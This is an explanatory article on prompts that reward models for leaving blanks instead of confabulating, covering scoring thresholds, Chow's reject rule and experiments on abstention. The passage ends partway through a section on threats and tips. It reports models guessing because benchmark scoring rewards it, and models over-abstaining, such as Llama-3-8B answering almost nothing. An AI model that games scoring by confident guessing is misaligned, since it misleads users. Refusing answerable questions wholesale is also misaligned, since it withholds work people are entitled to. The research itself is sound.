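# Prompts that reward leaving a blank: do they reduce confabulation, and in which language models?

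## What the technique is and how its effect is measured

A language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, will usually answer a question whether or not it has grounds for the answer. Researchers call a plausible false answer stated as fact a confabulation or, more often, a hallucination. One technique meant to reduce such answers without retraining the model is to add a few lines to the prompt. These tell the model to leave the answer blank if it is unsure, to say why, and to treat a wrong answer as worse than a blank.

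The technique is commonly used on contracts. In *3 Prompting Rules That Stopped My AI From Guessing*, Ahmed (2026) recounts giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a 22-page vendor agreement and a list of fields to fill in. A clause on page 8 set payment at "net 30", meaning that payment falls due 30 days after the invoice, but an amendment on page 14 changed this to net 45. The model returned net 30 and didn't mention the amendment. Because it had got 47 other fields right, Ahmed trusted it and built an invoice schedule on the wrong number. He then shows the output that a revised prompt produces, in which the payment field is blank and a note beside it points to net 30 on page 8 and net 45 on page 14. The example illustrates the technique, but Ahmed doesn't name the model behind the second output, and one contract couldn't establish how often the change helps.

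### The recipe

AI Fire's newsletter post *Apply This One Prompt Change* gives much the same recipe in four parts, and also capitalizes BLANK, EXTRACTED and INFERRED.

Ahmed's prompt tells the model to leave a blank when the value is missing or ambiguous, or when two passages conflict. It then forbids the model to guess, infer or supply a "most likely" answer. A permission instruction is a line that allows or asks for a blank when the model is unsure, with no scores attached. Many people use one by itself. *Tips for using prompts for contract custom fields*, a help page for contract software, suggests adding "If not explicitly stated in the text, leave it blank" to a request for an effective date. This covers a missing date but doesn't tell the model what to do when two dates disagree.

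OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* has a similar extraction prompt, which tells the model to return null (an empty value) for any field absent from the source "rather than guessing". The accompanying template allows null for the jurisdiction, the effective date and the termination clause but requires text for the party's name. If a document never names the party, the model can't follow both the instruction and the template. The output format therefore has to allow a blank in every field where a blank might be correct.

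Each blank then needs one sentence of explanation. Ahmed added this requirement because he couldn't tell from a bare blank whether the value was absent, contradictory or overlooked. He also thinks having to give a reason discourages needless blanks, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The next component is a penalty for errors. In his prompt, Ahmed tells the model it will get 1 point for a correct value, 0 for a blank with an explanation and minus 3 for a wrong value, and asks it to maximize its total. The scoring rule is only stated in the prompt. Ahmed acknowledges that nobody adds up the points, and they aren't used to train the model. Before Ahmed's post, Lord's *Accuracy Over Guesswork* (2025) offered the same scores as a working rule for people and AI assistants.

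Ahmed and AI Fire also describe the penalty in words, saying that a wrong answer is three times worse than a blank. Taken literally, this doesn't match the points scheme, in which a blank scores zero and the penalty for an error is three times the reward for a correct answer. Someone who saw only the verbal description could as easily suppose that a blank loses 1 point, an error loses 3 and a correct answer loses none. Answering would then be worthwhile above about 67% confidence, compared with 75% under the points scheme. Models may not be sensitive to so small a difference, but a prompt that gives all three numbers avoids the ambiguity.

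Last, the model tags each value as extracted, if the document states it, or inferred, if the model worked it out. In one of Ahmed's examples, a total contract value of $847,500 is extracted, while an annual value of $423,750 is inferred, because the model divided the total by a two-year term. Reviewers can then see which values rest on a judgment. This step can conflict with the first part of the recipe. A later, shorter version of Ahmed's *3 Prompting Rules That Stopped My AI From Guessing* forbids the model to infer from context but, two rules later, gives it a label for inferred values, so a model could reasonably follow either instruction. The full template in the longer version avoids the conflict by omitting the ban.

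### The older advice to give a model an "out"

Telling a model it may say "I don't know" was standard advice well before anyone attached points to that answer. Microsoft's *Prompt engineering techniques*, a guide from the GPT-4 period with examples set in 2023, includes a sample system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells an assistant to answer only from the supplied context and lets it say "I don't know" if it isn't sure. The guide warns that the model may not follow the instruction.

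Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, online by April 2024, calls the technique "giving Claude an out" (Claude is Anthropic's model). Its sample prompt asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and lets Claude reply "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". It also suggests a stricter version, telling Claude to answer only if it is very confident.

Anthropic's later guidance uses business documents instead of trivia. One sample prompt asks Claude to analyze a report on a possible acquisition and gives the exact sentence to use where the report lacks the necessary information. Another asks Claude to draft a press release, look for a quotation in the source documents to support each claim, and replace unsupported claims with empty square brackets, so a blank can also appear in the middle of ordinary prose. Anthropic writes that permission to admit uncertainty can "drastically reduce false information",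 but it gives no figures and cautions that errors will remain.

Not everyone got the same results. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a University of Maryland course note from autumn 2025, describes models as generally reluctant to say "I don't know" when they extract data. It reports little success with asking for "NA" in doubtful fields or for a confidence value.

Simply permitting a model to say "I don't know" doesn't specify how unsure it should be before doing so. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *I-CALM*, a study of prompts that combine announced points with other instructions. A stated scoring rule is an attempt to supply that threshold.

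### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

Researchers call it abstention when a model leaves a blank, writes "I don't know" or selects an "abstain" option instead of answering. The term covers situations that have little in common.

When a model abstains on a question that has an answer, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, the abstention indicates a gap in the model's knowledge. Other questions can't be answered from the information provided. Ahmed's example of a proper blank is the annual revenue field in a sales record, where the customer mentioned an "eight-figure range" on a call and declined to be more specific. No model could fill in that field from the call notes, however much it knew. A model can also refuse on safety grounds. If it declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may know the answer but withhold it because of what someone might do with it. Zong and colleagues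 exclude both unanswerable questions and safety refusals from their study and test only questions with a verifiable answer.

These cases should be counted separately because a blank means something different in each. If an answer exists, the model might have got it right, so a blank risks losing a correct answer. If the material contains no answer, any specific value is a confabulation and a blank loses nothing. Safety refusals have nothing to do with correctness, and counting them as factual caution would make a model that often refuses on safety grounds look more careful about facts than it is.

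Real documents don't always sort themselves so neatly. Ahmed's payment field looks like a case with no clear answer, since two clauses disagree. But he himself treats the amended net 45 as the term that the model should have found, and an amendment normally overrides the clause it amends. On that view the contract did contain the answer, and the blank withheld it. Someone who grades the output against a key that reads "net 45" would count a lost answer, and someone whose key reads "conflicting" would count a success. (For the person paying the invoices, either is better than a confident net 30.)

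### Measuring where the blanks fall

To judge a prompt, one has to know what answer each blank replaced. Zong and colleagues first let the model answer or abstain. After every abstention, they ask again and require a best guess. This forced guess shows what the model would have answered instead of leaving a blank.

The table below applies their method to ten invented questions, given to one model under two prompts. For simplicity, the model's answer or forced guess to each question is the same under both prompts, with six right and four wrong. Its blanks partly reflect what it knows under prompt A, but under prompt B it leaves every second question blank regardless of what it knows.

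| Question | Answer or forced guess | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | answered | answered |
| 2 | right | answered | blank |
| 3 | wrong | blank | answered |
| 4 | right | blank | blank |
| 5 | right | answered | answered |
| 6 | wrong | blank | blank |
| 7 | wrong | answered | answered |
| 8 | right | answered | blank |
| 9 | right | blank | answered |
| 10 | wrong | blank | blank |

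Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, which here is 50% under both prompts. The error rate among answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. Under prompt A, the model gives five answers and only its answer to question 7 is wrong, so the rate is 20%. Under prompt B, two of the five answers are wrong, so the rate is 40%.

Without any blanks, the model would have made four errors in ten answers, also 40%. Prompt B therefore halved the number of errors but did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Random blanking tends to have this effect because it removes right and wrong answers in proportion, although in a set this small, chance can shift the error rate either way. So a claim that a prompt "halved the errors" means little unless we also know how many answers it replaced with blanks.

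A higher point score also doesn't show that a model is choosing well which questions to leave blank. Under the 1, 0 and minus 3 rule, answering all ten questions scores minus 6, prompt B scores minus 3, prompt A scores plus 1, and leaving all ten blank scores 0. Prompt B gains three points over answering everything even though the model uses no judgment about which questions to skip, and leaving everything blank gains six.

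Two further measures use the forced guesses. Error capture is the share of would-be wrong answers that became blanks: three of four under prompt A, or 75%, and two of four under prompt B, or 50%. Correct-answer retention is the share of would-be correct answers that the model still gave, which comes to four of six (67%) and three of six (50%). A prompt can easily do well on one of these by doing badly on the other, so Zong and colleagues add the two and subtract 1. The result, the targeting score, also has a simpler form:

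targeting score = (share of wrong answers blanked) − (share of right answers blanked)

This gives 3/4 − 2/6, or about 0.42, for prompt A and 2/4 − 3/6, or 0, for prompt B. The measure is known as Youden's J and is used in statistics to evaluate diagnostic tests. Here, a blank counts as a positive test for a wrong answer. A model that blanks every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1, and a model that answers everything or nothing scores 0. A negative score means that the model blanks right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

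The targeting score assumes that the forced guess is the answer the model would otherwise have given, but a model that has just declined to answer might guess differently when pressed. The score also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the test under prompt B had five more fields with no answer in the document, and the model left them all blank. Any forced guess there would be wrong, so error capture would rise to seven of nine while retention stayed at 50%, and the targeting score would rise from 0 to 0.28. Yet the model would be no better than before at telling what it knows from what it doesn't. An evaluator who wants to measure both this ability and the ability to recognize that the document has no answer has to score the two kinds of question separately.

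Methods are also hard to compare because one that produces more blanks will often show fewer errors among its answers for that reason alone. Zong and colleagues handle this by matching coverage. They collect the model's stated confidence, which is the probability of being right that it reports in words or numbers. They then rank the answers by confidence and keep the highest-ranked ones, matching the number of answers given under the prompt they are testing. If the prompt does no better than this selection, its wording has added nothing beyond a simple confidence cut-off.

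The available kinds of evidence can establish different things. Controlled experiments on questions with known answers can show whether a model leaves blanks mainly where it would have been wrong or just answers less often, if they record the answers that the blanks replaced. One way to do this is to force a guess. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, which compares nine open models on 247 obscure questions, instead runs each question with and without an instruction permitting abstention and counts how many right and wrong answers turn into expressions of doubt. Tests in which no correct answer is available measure how often a model invents one, but they can't show whether the prompt also suppresses correct answers. Vendors' guides document what the companies recommend, mostly without data. Practitioners' reports use real documents, but the same person has usually written the prompt,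 chosen the files and graded the output, so the reports are more useful for wording and for ways things go wrong than for the size of any effect.

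## What theory predicts from a stated scoring rule

The case for announcing a penalty starts from the claim that models guess because guessing has been rewarded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The four authors, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They discuss how a model initially learns from text, and then the tests developers use to compare models.

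### Why models guess

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way tends to produce false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof uses the model to classify a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements in this test.

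A good model seldom misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern it could learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, illustrates this with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn from them to tell cats from dogs, but it will never learn to predict a pet's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts like these, which is roughly the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

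The reasoning draws on an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 fish in a catch are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a large share of birthdays seen only once suggests that many others never appeared, and for each of those a model has one right date and 364 wrong ones to choose from. The model therefore needn't get the facts seen once wrong. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the model that roughly matches the minimum memorizes every fact it has seen and errs only on the rest.

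The result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Such a model attempts an answer about as often as the text does, even when it has no basis for one. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make nothing up, but it wouldn't be calibrated in this sense. The result doesn't explain why models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real titles tend to appear in many places. It also doesn't explain Ahmed's "net 30", since GPT-4o was given the whole contract.

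Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that doesn't know a birthday and guesses "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a blank always scores 0. Whatever the model believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so its best guess has a higher expected score than a blank. Search tools don't remove this incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score when the search finds no clear answer.

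*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that even a random guess beats a blank on a multiple-choice test, but on an open-ended question, guessing gains the model nothing unless it has some information.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

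The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. By accuracy alone, the older model scores two percentage points higher, despite making almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order. If each error lost a full point, both models would score below zero, which is worse than leaving every answer blank.

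The proof shows which policy earns the highest score on a test, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing this explains. Kalai and colleagues infer that models guess because developers optimize for such scores. That is plausible, but they don't train the same model under two grading schemes to check.

### From points to a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the test question, so that a model can take the penalty for an error into account. A prompt like Ahmed's does the same outside a test.

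Let *c* be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let L be the penalty, the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and a blank 0. The answer earns 1 point with probability *c* and loses L points with probability 1 − *c*, so its expected score is *c* − L(1 − *c*). A blank scores 0 for certain. Answering is at least as good as a blank when:

*c* − L(1 − *c*) ≥ 0

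*c*(1 + L) ≥ L

*c* ≥ L/(1 + L)

The last line gives the confidence threshold. Answering scores better than leaving a blank if the probability of being right is above this threshold, and the same if it is equal to it. The table shows four penalties and what each implies for an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice at 80% |
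|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | blank |
| 100 | about 99% | −19.2 | blank |

As the penalty grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Raising the penalty from 9 to 100 moves the threshold by only nine percentage points. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) put a penalty of 100 into prompts for school mathematics problems and told the models to maximize their expected reward. The 2025 preprint of the *Nature* paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the published version.

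If a model accurately estimates its chance of being right and follows the rule, it answers only when that chance is at least L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Apart from chance variation, the measured error rate among its answers should therefore be at most 1/(1 + L), or 25% for a penalty of 3 and 10% for a penalty of 9. As the penalty rises, the model should answer fewer questions, dropping those it is least likely to get right.

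This prediction applies only if the model is told the rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores question-answering products with a penalty of 4, which implies a threshold of 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the penalty. It therefore measures how readily they abstain by default, and a poor score doesn't show that a product would ignore a penalty stated in its prompt.

Rewarding blanks can set the same threshold as penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −L, adding L to each score and dividing by 1 + L gives 1, L/(1 + L) and 0. This rescaling doesn't change which choice has the higher expected score. With a penalty of 3, a blank earns 0.75, so answering has the higher expected score when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their own test of four models because they consider it simpler for the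 credit for a blank to equal the threshold. The two versions are equivalent for someone who maximizes points, but a language model may respond to them differently.

### Why "three times worse than a blank" sets no threshold

The same calculation works for any three scores. If a correct answer scores R, a blank B and a wrong answer W, answering is worthwhile when:

*c* ≥ (B − W)/(R − W)

The numerator is the score for a blank minus the score for a wrong answer, and the denominator is the score for a right answer minus the score for a wrong answer. The table applies the formula to Ahmed's points and to two literal readings of "three times worse than a blank".

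| Correct | Blank | Wrong | Calculation | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | −3 | 3/4 | 75% |
| +1 | −1 | −3 | 2/4 | 50% |
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 2/3 | 67% |

The phrase leaves out the value of a correct answer. Under both literal readings, a wrong answer loses exactly three times as many points as a blank, but the thresholds differ because a correct answer earns a point in one and nothing in the other.

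Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number does not change the confidence threshold for answering. The threshold is 75% under a rule of +1, 0 and −3, and also under +10, 0 and −30. If a model leaves more blanks under the larger numbers, it is reacting to something other than expected score, perhaps the severity of the wording.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers first worked out this trade-off for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition, including the option of rejecting a character, as a decision that should minimize expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which Kalai and colleagues cite as a source for penalizing errors, described the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarized the rule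 as finding the most probable reading and rejecting the character if that reading's probability is below a threshold. The best threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized relative to rejections.

The formula for a penalty L is a case of Chow's rule. A blank scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L points less, so the loss from a blank is 1/(1 + L) of the loss from an error. Chow's threshold is 1 minus that fraction, which is again L/(1 + L).

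*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to apply Chow's rule, a model only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a model that can't tell 88% from 96% still makes the right choice. Errors that put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold do matter, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates are inaccurate.

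A character reader also has to apply its threshold, because an engineer built it in, whereas a language model gets the rule in its prompt and may not act on it.

### What has to hold for the prompt to work

The model first needs a signal of its own uncertainty that tends to be higher when it is about to be wrong. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer, right or wrong. It would answer everything under any penalty below 19 and nothing under any penalty above 19. Either way, it would not single out the questions it would get wrong. The signal can also be informative but too optimistic. If a model is 90% confident in each of a group of answers but only 60% of them are right, it will give them all under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

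According to Kalai and colleagues, pretraining often gives models a reasonable signal of how likely an answer is to be correct, but later training can distort it. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model's probabilities match its accuracy well. They contrast pretrained models with those that have been through reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs). Zong and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident.

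The model must also treat the rule as applying to the answer at hand. In a long prompt about a 22-page contract, the scoring rule may be one line among many instructions, some of which require a complete table.

The model then has to turn its confidence signal into a decision. Ahmed's prompt gives the points and leaves the model to work out that they imply a 75% confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating both the threshold and the penalty, so the model only has to compare its confidence with the threshold. A model might be able to report that it is 60% sure but never use that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

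Finally, the output format must let the model leave a blank.

We can't tell from theory whether a given model meets these conditions. The threshold describes how an ideal test-taker would behave if it wanted points. Students who sit exams with negative marking, such as India's engineering entrance exam, know the rule and care about the mark. A language model receives no points in an ordinary conversation, and a rule that would change the ideal test-taker's behavior may not affect a model that has never trained on one. Training with real penalties is a different intervention from stating a rule in the prompt, because it changes the model itself.

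Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for answering when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstaining when it doesn't, at every threshold. They write that existing models "may or may not exhibit" it. Their preprint opens with an example of a simpler instruction. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

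## Experiments that only permit or urge a blank

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, but their prompt didn't mention points. Prompts like this, which rely on words alone, vary in force. Mild ones permit the model to leave a blank, plain ones tell it to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, and extreme ones add pleas, threats or warnings of disaster. Researchers have tried all three kinds, but mostly on different models and questions, so we can't attribute every difference in their results to the wording.

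### Mild permission

*Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, one person's project that hasn't been peer reviewed, tested a mildly worded prompt. Nine open models answered 247 questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages. One system prompt specified only the answer format, while the other also suggested leaving the answer blank when uncertain. A separate language model then classified each response as correct, incorrect or doubtful.

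The models switched to expressing doubt under the second prompt for 17.4% of the answers they had got wrong under the first (95% interval 15.2% to 19.7%), and for 9.5% of those they had got right (6.4% to 13.1%). The difference is 7.9 percentage points (3.9 to 11.8), so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the answer under the first prompt stands in for a forced guess, the targeting score is about 0.08, which is much nearer to blanking at random than to perfect targeting.

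Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 wrong and 40 right, and reacts to the permission at these average rates. About 10 of the wrong answers and about 4 of the right ones disappear. That leaves 86 answers, 50 of them wrong, so the error rate among answers falls from 60% to about 58%, which a reader would hardly notice.

The exchange looks worse for a model that is usually right. With 90 correct answers and 10 errors, the same rates would remove about 9 correct answers and fewer than 2 errors. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the two most accurate models tested, Llama-405B and Qwen-72B, were also the most selective. The GPT-oss models, which OpenAI released openly, were not clearly selective, since their intervals for the difference include zero. DeepSeek's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, behaved more like GPT-oss than like Llama-405B.

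These comparisons between models are less reliable than the average across models. A model that gets a fifth of 247 questions right has only about 50 correct answers, so if five of them turn into doubt, that is 10%. Models also don't always answer the same prompt the same way. If their wrong answers are less stable than their right ones, some of the difference could appear even if the prompt didn't permit a blank. Running the first prompt twice would show how much.

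### A plain "I don't know"

In individual cases, a direct instruction can get a model to leave a blank instead of inventing an answer. Shaw (2025), in *Can you prompt LLMs to admit when they don't know the answer?*, gave GPT-4o a photograph of cards from Set, a game in which players look for three cards that fit together under certain rules. The model named three cards, one of which wasn't in the photograph. When he added "If you're not able to answer this question reliably, tell me", it replied that it couldn't read the cards accurately enough. The photograph did contain a valid set, which Shaw found with a short program, but GPT-4o hadn't found it without the instruction either.

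In another trial, Shaw told GPT-4o to reply with a shrugging emoji if it didn't know. It replied with the emoji when he asked for a ten-line program to calculate tides in three places. Without the instruction, it had written a program that produced the same simple wave for every location. With the instruction, it still wrote a working program to solve Set, so it hadn't stopped answering altogether. But Shaw reports only a handful of trials, and he has seen a model decline a question that it had previously answered.

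Zong and colleagues measured the effect on a much larger scale, using PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about little-known subjects. One prompt just asks the model to answer. The other, included as a baseline for their longer prompt with announced points, adds "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" The table shows how three models responded.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | Targeting score |
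|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | answer only | 97.0% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | answer only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 |
| Llama-3-8B | answer only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 0.048 |
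| Llama-3-8B | "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.006 |

GPT-5 mini answered far fewer questions. For every 100 questions, its errors fell from 52 to 6 and its correct answers from 45 to 23. Gemini's errors fell from 44 to 23 and its correct answers from 56 to 48. GPT-5 mini thus lost one correct answer for every two errors it avoided, and Gemini lost one for about every 2.7. Both results are worthwhile if an error does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good, but GPT-5 mini would leave too many blanks for someone who needs most of the fields in a document filled in.

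Llama-3-8B answered only about 30 of more than 14,000 questions. Its error rate among those answers is the lowest in the table, but with so few answers the uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way. Its targeting score is close to zero because it withheld nearly all its correct answers along with its errors. Under Ahmed's rule of 1, 0 and minus 3, it would still outscore Gemini, with about 0 points per 100 questions against minus 21.

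Gemini's result allows a fairer test of the wording, because Zong and colleagues also applied their confidence cut-off to its answers at 70.6% coverage, almost the same as under the plain instruction. With the cut-off, the error rate among the remaining answers was 33.0%, against 32.5% with the plain instruction, and the targeting score was 0.328, against 0.306. The plain instruction did about as well as the cut-off, and it does not require collecting and ranking confidence figures.

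Some details of the set-up limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. The prompt asks for a best guess in the same reply as "I don't know", so a model could admit ignorance and still name an answer. This may make it more willing to abstain than if it had to leave the field empty. Zong and colleagues also ran GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting, and more reasoning might change what it withholds. There is some doubt about which model this was, because they call it GPT-5 mini throughout but their appendix gives the identifier "openai/gpt-5.5" without explanation.

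On harder questions, the plain instruction prevented many errors, but the answers models still gave were only slightly more reliable. SimpleQA-Verified is a set of short factual questions that the three models mostly got wrong. When the prompt just asked for an answer, 87.3% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. With the instruction, it answered only 15.7% of the questions, and 82.2% of those answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, errors fell from 87 to 13, mainly because the model answered fewer questions, and correct answers fell from 13 to 3. With the same instruction, Gemini answered 61.8%, and its error rate among answers fell from 72.6% to 67.5%. Llama-3-8B answered none.

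*AbstentionBench* tests 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention there too, but the researchers concluded that it didn't fix the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. That conclusion fits Llama-3-8B well, but it is stronger than the PopQA figures support, since GPT-5 mini and Gemini both replaced wrong answers with blanks much more often than right ones.

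### When "unknown" attracts answers

An option to abstain may also act as a suggestion to abstain. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, gave five models logic problems in which a conclusion could be true, false or impossible to determine from the premises. "Unknown" was the right answer to half of them. The basic prompt listed and defined all three options, and another version added a line suggesting that the answer was "Unknown". The table gives the share of problems each model got right.

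| Model | Listed: true or false problems | Listed: unknown problems | Suggested: true or false problems | Suggested: unknown problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21% | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 27% | 21% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 52% | 19% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 67% | 5% | 98% |

Even when the prompt merely listed "Unknown" as an option, most of the models did better on the problems where that was the right answer. Ling and colleagues also report that the models chose it frequently overall. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved only 18% of the problems that did have an answer, so its success on the others is not good evidence that it can recognize what can't be determined. When the prompt suggested answering "Unknown", Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo gave that answer to every problem.

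Overall accuracy can hide this, as GPT-4o's results show. The suggestion raised its overall accuracy from 45% to 57% because half the problems were undecidable and it now got nearly all of those right, but its accuracy on the other half fell by two-thirds. On a real document where most fields have a value, the same shift would greatly reduce accuracy.

How a prompt explains the option may also matter. When Ling and colleagues left out the definitions and wrote only "True, False, or Unknown", GPT-4o's success fell from 63% to 12% on the true or false problems and rose from 27% to 70% on the undecidable ones. The other four models didn't show this pattern, but GPT-4o's result is still a reason to spell out when a blank is right, as Ahmed's prompt does.

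The comparison between the two prompts measures the effect of a line that suggests the answer, which goes well beyond permission to abstain. It doesn't measure how often models choose "Unknown" just because it is on the list. That would require running the same problems with and without the option. The evidence is also limited because the models are old and deducing a conclusion from premises is a different task from recalling a fact.

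### Alarm, threats and tips

Some prompts try to make a model more cautious by warning of severe consequences for mistakes. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested one on 2,079 questions that combine text and images. They made just under half of these unanswerable, for instance by masking part of a diagram, hiding pages or rewriting the question to ask for something the image doesn't show. Their standard prompt doesn't mention abstaining. The alternative adds warnings that any wrong answer could have "extreme negative impacts" and that the user will be "imprisoned and fined" for the model's mistakes. It asks the model to answer only if it is "super confident", and otherwise to say "I Don't Know" and explain why it is unsure.

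In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the standard prompt and the second is for the alarmed one. Correct answers are given as a share of all answerable questions, so leaving one blank lowers this share.

| Questions | Model | Unanswerable questions left blank | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% |
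| Science and engineering | GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% |
| Science and engineering | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% |
| Long documents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| Long documents | GPT-5 | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
| Long documents | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

Abstention rose sharply on unanswerable questions, and the models didn't stop answering altogether, as Llama-3-8B did on PopQA. Judging from the overall abstention rates, they left only 2% to 11% of the answerable questions blank with the alarmed prompt. The loss of correct answers was mostly small. Madhusudhan and colleagues report a loss of 1% to 5%, although their figures for GPT-5 on science questions show a fall of 6.5 percentage points.

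The new prompt combines a threat with permission to abstain, a demand for high confidence and a request for a reason. The standard prompt has none of these, so the threat may not account for the whole effect. Calmly telling the model to say "I don't know" if unsure might have worked about as well. Testing that would require giving the same permission with and without the threat.

Other results from the study suggest that a calm prompt can work. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to consider what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. On science questions, it left 62.8% of the unanswerable ones blank and got 64.3% of the answerable ones right, both better than with the alarmed prompt. The calm prompt was too cautious on long documents, where the model left 82.8% of the unanswerable questions blank but got only 46.4% of the answerable ones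 right.

The researchers got a similar result with GPT-5 without mentioning abstention in the prompt. They asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5 and counted any answer scored 3 or lower as a blank. On long documents, this caught 58.6% of the unanswerable questions and kept correct answers at 61.7%, slightly better than the alarmed prompt on both measures. The comparison slightly favors this method, because the researchers chose the cut-off after trying four on the same questions.

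Even with the alarmed prompt, a model often tries to resolve a contradiction instead of abstaining. Given that prompt and an instruction to reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 86% of document questions when the researchers had removed evidence, but on only 38% when they had added a note contradicting the material. The 38% figure is based on 85 questions, but it is directly relevant to contracts with conflicting clauses, like Ahmed's. In these questions, as in his case, one could argue that the document still contained the answer.

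Other researchers have tested whether threats and rewards make models more accurate. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, a report from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared a normal prompt with eight variations. One threatened to kick a puppy if the model got the question wrong, and another offered a trillion-dollar tip. Five models answered each of 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times under each prompt.

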